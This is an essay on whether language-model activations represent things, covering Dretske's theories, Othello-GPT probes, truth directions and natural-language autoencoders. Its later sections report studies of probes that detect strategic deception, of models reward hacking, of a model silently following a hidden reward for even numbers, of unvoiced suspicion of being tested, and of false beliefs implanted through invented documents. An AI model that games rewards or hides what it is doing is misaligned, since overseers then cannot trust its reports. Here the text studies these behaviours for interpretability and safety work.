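An example from Goldstein and Levinstein shows how to test whether a language model's activation carries information, whether the model uses that information, and whether the activation can misrepresent. After the words "I ate these", the model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If a probe can tell from the activation at "these" whether the word is singular or plural, the activation carries that information. To test use, researchers can remove what the probe reads and check whether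 "apples" is still more probable. To test misrepresentation, they can change the activation from plural to singular without changing the prompt. If "apple" is now more probable, the model is treating "these" as singular.

Removing information cleanly is difficult. The LEACE method changes activations as little as possible while preventing linear probes from doing better than guessing, but the network's later layers are nonlinear and might still use the information that remains. Cruder methods can damage unrelated abilities, so a drop in performance is good evidence that the network used the removed information only if removing something irrelevant causes a smaller drop.

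The information condition is too weak on its own, as Alex Flint argued in a 2021 series of online posts about how knowledge accumulates in physical systems. *Knowledge Is Not Just Mutual Information* compares a computer that only stores its raw sensor data with one that uses the data to work out where things are. By the data-processing inequality, the raw data carry at least as much information about the surroundings as anything computed from them, yet the computer that only stores its data seems to know less.

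Flint also doubted that knowledge could be defined by its effects on action. If a ship's crew maps a coastline and the ship sinks with the map before anyone has used it, the map still seems to contain knowledge. This is a good objection to requiring every representation to affect behaviour, but a weaker one if the requirement applies to types of representation. People make maps because earlier maps helped ships. Similarly, a type of activation could represent plurals even in a sentence where it doesn't affect the next word.

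The misrepresentation condition is more controversial. Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts nearly the same information condition and a similar condition about use, but argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so the possibility of error need not be a condition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats the possibility of error as a test that a theory of content has to pass, not as something that helps determine what a state represents.

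Whoever is right, changing the network's state for "these" to singular is fairly weak evidence that the network can make errors, because the experimenter caused this one, just as someone can mislead a magnetic bacterium by holding a bar magnet near it. An error that arose without intervention, in which a wrong state led to the matching wrong output, would be more convincing.

### What Dretske would add

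| Condition | Test | Dretske's 1981 account | Dretske's 1988 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Probe, with controls | Required during learning, with a probability of 1 | Same |
| Use | Remove the information | Required for belief, since a belief has to help control output | Required, and the state must have gained control *because* it carried the information |
| Misrepresentation | Change the activation | Possible once learning has ended | Possible once the state has a function |

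Both accounts depend on history, which Harding's conditions leave out. Fodor objected to the 1981 account that nothing marks the end of a child's learning. This is less of a problem for a network, because its weights stop changing when training stops. The rest of his objection still applies, since anything that would have produced the state during training seems to be part of its content.

The 1981 account also has trouble with whole activations. It takes a state's content from the most specific information the state carries, which for a whole activation would be the entire prompt. One therefore has to look at part of the activation, such as the weighted sum of its numbers that a linear probe calculates. Researchers call the weights in such a sum a direction.

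Changing an activation can show that it controls the output, but not why it came to do so, which the 1988 account also requires. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training supplies this history, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help survival. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in a direction that lowers the error, but they do not think this difference matters. I think they are right, at least for Dretske, who relied on learning by reward. A different problem is that training a network often creates a state and its effects together, whereas the rat's brain state indicated the light before it had any effect on bar-pressing.

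Researchers can observe a network's training history by saving copies of the network as it trains. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues followed a small network as it learned modular addition, which people use to add hours on a clock. The network first memorised the examples and failed on new ones. Later it developed a general method, equivalent to adding angles around a circle, and then lost the memorised answers. A similar record could show whether a state began to affect the output when it became a good guide to some property, and whether it did so for that reason.

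### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether a network represents something it was never shown uses Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" gives the squares but not the colours, and a disc can change colour many times during a game.

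Li and colleagues trained the network on about 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict the next move, and it wasn't given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Every game starts with one of four moves. When they left all the games starting with one of those moves out of the training data, the network still did about as well on the omitted games, so it can't simply have memorised them.

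They then trained a probe with a hidden layer to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained network. An untrained network's activations also determine the moves, and therefore the board, so training didn't add this information but made it much easier to use.

As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the probe might still have worked out the board for itself from the list of moves. To test this, Li and colleagues intervened on the activations:

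1. They chose a position in a game and one disc to flip, say from white to black.
2. They adjusted the activation until the probe read that disc as black.
3. They repeated this at several later layers, because those layers could otherwise restore the original colour from information they had not changed.
4. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the *altered* board.

The network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board without the intervention, and 0.12 with it. For altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised moves for these boards, because they could not occur in its training data.

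This is strong evidence of use. It also meets Harding's misrepresentation condition, because the moves in the prompt imply that the disc is white, while the network predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were black. But the experimenters caused this error. A better place to look for natural errors would be the version of the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games, since about 5% of its top predictions were illegal. One could check whether the probe misclassifies a disc in a way that would make the illegal move legal.

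### Mine and yours

At first, even the best linear probe misclassified about a fifth of the squares, so it seemed that the network represented the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the errors to the labels. When they labelled discs "mine" or "yours", from the perspective of the player about to move, linear probes correctly classified more than 99% of squares in the later layers.

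In Othello, a disc is black if it is "mine" and it is black's turn, or if it is "yours" and it is white's turn. Its colour is therefore the exclusive-or of its owner and the turn, which a linear probe can't compute.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by moving an activation along the direction from "mine" to "yours", which worked at least as well as the earlier interventions. Their labels also fit the task better, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player, whatever their colour. On Dretske's 1988 account, this is a reason to say that the state represents ownership rather than colour, since ownership explains why the state helped the network during training.

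### A board or a set of legal moves

A later paper, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), describes how the network works out the board using many narrow rules, each of which applies to a particular pattern of moves and discs. The network could still represent the board this way, since people also use rules of thumb to keep track of things. But because it relies on these rules, its representation is likely to fail in unusual positions.

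Keyon Vafa and colleagues raised a stronger doubt in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained networks on Othello moves, then further trained them to produce the board. When these networks got the board wrong, the wrong board often had the same legal next moves as the right one. This would make sense if the network's states had the function of indicating which moves are legal and tracked discs only as far as this required.

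Stich's question about whether the rat's state represents the light or the food also applies here, but an experimenter can do more to answer it with a network. Flipping a disc that makes no difference to the next legal moves would still change which moves are legal later in the game. If the network's later predictions matched the board with the disc flipped, that would be evidence that its state represents the board rather than only the next legal moves.

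In an earlier study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns it suggested were possible, but the street map implied by its answers included streets that could not exist, and it often failed when they forced it to take detours. So a network can do its ordinary task almost perfectly without a coherent model of what the task is about. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, and that mastering them may not show that a network has a model of physical causes and effects.

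### From text to the world

A text about cats does not determine what cats are like in the way that a list of Othello moves determines the board. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how numbers that a network derives from text could be about anything except text. They start from Stevan Harnad's puzzle about someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. This person can look up one string of characters after another but seems never to find out what any of them refers to.

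Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models trained only on text escape this problem, particularly those fine-tuned using human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If people prefer true answers, training selects internal states partly for how they relate to the world, not just for how well they predict text. This is close to what Dretske asked for in 1988. The argument is weaker where people reward answers that only sound right. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that adding pictures or giving the model a body would not automatically help.

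Goldstein and Levinstein think that even predicting the next word may be enough for a model to represent the world. A causal chain connects cats to a model's activations, because cats cause people to write about them and this text shapes the activations. A model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook would also benefit from keeping track of physics. They conclude that language models represent the world, because their states carry information, affect output, support sensible reasoning, have a structure similar to what they represent, and result from a kind of selection. They leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act.

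The causal chain from cats to an activation also passes through what people write about cats, so the activation could be about cats or about the writing. On Mallory's view, it would be about the writing. Cases where people usually write something false distinguish the two views.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend externalism about AI, the view that what a system's states are about depends partly on things outside it. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they discuss a program that gives Lucie a poor credit rating. Which Lucie the rating is about depends on whose records it came from, and nobody could find that out just by inspecting the program. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue for starting with what language models do, such as answering questions, rather than with their low-level workings.

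Chalmers replies that people who interpret a network can take its surroundings into account when they know about them. When they don't, they can use descriptions that depend less on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This seems enough for most monitoring, since someone who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive its user rarely needs to settle what fixes the reference of "water".

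Chalmers also finds that most theories of content rely on information, use or both. Information seems to work better for perception, and use for abstract concepts such as democracy. Some recent tools combine the two. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects individual units in language models by both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The units generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers, and they could steer a model about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead, so a model may still carry information it has stopped using.

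### States read as beliefs about truth

Several groups have looked for a state that marks whether a network treats a statement as true. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave language models simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country, and found directions in the activations that separated true statements from false ones. When they moved the activation for a false statement along such a direction, the model became more likely to label the statement true, which is evidence that the model uses this information as well as carrying it.

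A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting something other than truth, such as whether people often write the statement. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested earlier probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) by adding "not" to the statements. Probes that had done well on the original statements did badly on the negated ones. According to *Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), this happens because models have one direction that tracks truth and another whose relation to truth reverses when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on statements without "not" mixes the two directions.

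Herrmann and Levinstein then proposed four standards in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A state that represents belief should be accurate on subjects the model knows about, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. A coherent state, for example, should not mark both a statement and its negation as true. Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's conditions on information and use, while coherence and uniformity are reasons to call the state a belief and not just a representation.

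Researchers have no independent record of what a model believes, so they usually train these probes to predict what is *true*. If a model believes some falsehoods, a probe with perfect accuracy on that task cannot be reading its beliefs. The best test cases are therefore statements that a model is known to get wrong.

Researchers can create such cases by editing a model. In one experiment, they changed a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to travel to Rome. But Chalmers notes that the change was fragile, because the model did not name the Eiffel Tower when the prompt began by asking about a tower in Rome. He also points out that this method identifies what a state represents almost entirely by its effects on output, with no role for what the state correlates with.

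Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got better results by training models on many invented documents that took a false claim for granted. The models often used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged, and truth probes classified it much like the models' genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world held up less well, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge. I think this is the best evidence that such probes can detect what a model takes to be true, since here the probe makes the same error as the model. The result also fits Dretske's account of how a state can be false, although here the experimenters made the learning itself misleading.

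Other probes detect whether a model is being honest. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in their tests, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. They did not think this was good enough for a robust defence. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by cheating on a task. But a probe can't establish that the model knows it is cheating. The signal might track the opportunity to cheat, or features of the cheating itself, without representing that the model is cheating. To show that it does represent this, one would have to change the signal and find that the model behaved as if it had a different view of what it was doing.

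### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question that its designer thought to ask. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers, including intermediate steps in its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole paragraphs. They train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. They measure success by

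fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the text was no help. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

If the reconstruction were perfect, the text would carry all the information that the activation carries. But training does not require the text to be true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that they depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

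Many details in the texts are nevertheless false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check this only for claims about the prompt. It is uncertain whether the same rules of thumb apply to claims about what the model was thinking, because nobody can look that up.

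They also tested whether the model uses the information in its activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text produced from its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the text to fit "mouse", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then no longer ended the rhyme with "rabbit", and its most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". This might only show that adding "mouse" to an activation makes the model more likely to write "mouse".

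Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and applied the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change of activation. The edit did not specify odd numbers as the answer to give, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward.

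The best candidate for an error that no experimenter planned comes from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the texts described the user as really a Russian speaker well before the model began its answer. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Subtle signs of translation had therefore predicted the language of the answer well during training, and the model later responded in the same way to users who had simply written in English.

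This comes close to satisfying Dretske's 1988 account, because a state affects behaviour and the training history would explain why it does. But it is unclear what the state represents. If it represents that the user speaks Russian, it was wrong. If it represents only that the answer should be in Russian, it may have been an instruction that the model carried out correctly, and instructions are not true or false.

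Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the texts to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. They counted a conversation as showing suspicion if any of the texts for 50 randomly chosen tokens did. More than 5% of conversations met this criterion on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and pushing activations towards a representation of being tested raised it. These results show that the texts track something related to testing, though the rate doesn't measure the model's confidence.

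Among 50 ordinary programming conversations, the method flagged two, both about designing tests for AI models. A model helping someone write a test has to represent testing, but it doesn't have to believe that it is being tested. Chalmers makes the same point about concepts in general, noting that finding "kill" and "humans" both active in a model does not show whether it represents killing humans or not killing them, or whether this is its goal, its prediction or only a supposition.
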